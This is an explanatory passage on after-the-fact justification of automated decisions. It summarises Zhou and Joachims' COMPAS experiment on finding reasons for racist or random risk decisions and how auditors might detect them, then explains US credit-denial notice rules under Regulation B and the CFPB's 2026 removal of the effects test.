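Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, tested how easily a dishonest decision-maker could find acceptable reasons after the fact. They used public records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The records included scores from COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and showed who was arrested again within two years. After removing unsuitable cases, they had records for 6,172 people, and used 4,937 to look for justifications and 1,235 as test cases.

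Each justification had the form "people with these characteristics are significantly more (or less) likely to reoffend than the whole group". It had to meet three conditions:

- It was simple, using at most two or three characteristics.
- Anyone could verify it in the public records with a standard statistical test.
- It fitted the person and supported the decision.

The program could use a person's criminal record and current charge, but not their race, sex or age. It tried every combination and kept all those that passed the test, without correcting for the number of attempts. When a program runs many tests, some groups will look unusual by chance.

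Using justifications that cite at most two characteristics, 846 of the 1,235 people (68.5%) could be called high-risk on one justification and low-risk on another. This can happen because everyone belongs to many groups. People with no previous convictions might reoffend less than average while people facing a particular charge reoffend more, and the same man could belong to both groups.

Zhou and Joachims then tried to defend four sets of decisions. The first came from COMPAS. The second was deliberately racist, ranking people by race and labelling the same proportion high-risk as COMPAS did. The third was always right about who would reoffend, and the fourth was random.

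They also asked whether an auditor who could see all the cases would notice the deception. For one measure, they took the justification given to each person, found everyone else it fit, and calculated the share who received the same decision. They call the average of these shares *sufficiency*, but it differs from the heatmap test of that name. The table shows results for justifications with up to three characteristics.

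| Decisions | Cases with a supporting justification (%) | Sufficiency without race | Sufficiency with race allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91.6 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| Racist | 88.3 | 0.617 | 0.923 |
| Always right | 91.7 | 0.668 | 0.681 |
| Random | 83.5 | 0.498 | 0.503 |

The program could generate justifications for 88.3% of the racist decisions without mentioning race. Sufficiency was somewhat lower for the racist decisions than for the COMPAS decisions, but Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold that would reveal a dishonest system. Even honest justifications conflict with some decisions if they have to be simple.

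The clearest sign of racism appeared when the justifications could mention race, as an auditor testing a suspicion might allow. Sufficiency rose from 0.617 to 0.923 for the racist decisions and hardly changed for the others. An auditor could make this comparison using only the cases and decisions, without any explanation from the decision-maker.

In their simulation, Zhou and Joachims assumed that people would accept any reason that met the study's conditions. A defendant's lawyer might well ask about the evidence on the other side. Defenders of justification could also say that one favourable statistic is a poor justification, because a good one would weigh all the relevant evidence. Consistency checks should work better when the stated reason is a definite rule, such as a minimum credit score of 720, than when it is a generalisation with many exceptions. Still, the experiment shows that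 a true and relevant statement in favour of a decision is weak evidence that the decision-maker used it.

### What an American lender has to disclose

When an American lender refuses credit, it must send the applicant a notice that gives the real reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, calls a refusal an "adverse action" and also requires the reasons to be specific. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that it isn't enough to say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

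According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on these notices, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

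The commentary suggests two ways for a lender to choose the principal reasons in a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. In this invented example, an applicant needs 98 points to pass.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
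|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 41 | 40 | 50 |
| Income | 28 | 30 | 46 |
| Time at address | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Postcode | 5 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 83 | 100 | 126 |

Compared with people who just passed, she falls furthest short on postcode (15 points), then income (2). Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest short on income (18), then postcode (13). The two methods measure slightly different things, as do the tests that give different results for which heatmap is most faithful. The regulation doesn't fix the number of reasons, though the commentary says more than four are unlikely to help, so this lender could list both income and postcode.

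A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to disclose a credit score that it used and the main factors that lowered that score. According to the CFPB's commentary, a lender that makes this disclosure must still give its reasons for the refusal.

In 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a circular on notices for decisions made by complex algorithms. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. The duty to give accurate reasons remains in Regulation B and its commentary, and the CFPB's 2026 amendments to other parts of the regulation did not change it.

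### Whether the lender may use the postcode

A different part of Regulation B sets which reasons are lawful, however accurately the lender reports them. Lenders may not discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. A scoring system may use age as a variable if being elderly doesn't count against an applicant, but it may not use any of the other protected characteristics.

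Postcodes are not on the list, but they can be closely related to race or national origin. Until 2026, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be unlawful if it disproportionately hurt a protected group and the lender had no legitimate justification for it. The wording dated from 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

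In April 2026, the CFPB removed the test. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act forbids neutral criteria only if they serve as proxies for protected characteristics and are designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people on that basis. The CFPB argues that the Act's text does not mention effects, and that the old test might push lenders to consider protected characteristics. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were from opponents of the change, many of whom said the test was especially important now that lenders use AI.

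The CFPB set the new rule to take effect on July 21, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May to overturn it. The Supreme Court has accepted claims based on effects under another law, the Fair Housing Act, so a home loan might face a stricter test than a car loan.

A refusal based on postcode could therefore be unlawful under the old standard and lawful under the new one, even with the same model and notice. The new standard also depends on facts outside the model. Suppose two lenders have identical scoring systems that use postcodes, one because postcodes predict missed payments and the other to keep out an ethnic group. Both would send the same accurate notice to the same applicant, but only the second lender would break the CFPB's rule. Researchers could show exactly how many points the postcode took off the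 applicant's score in each system, but to tell the lenders apart, an investigator would need evidence, such as emails or testimony, of why each one used postcodes.
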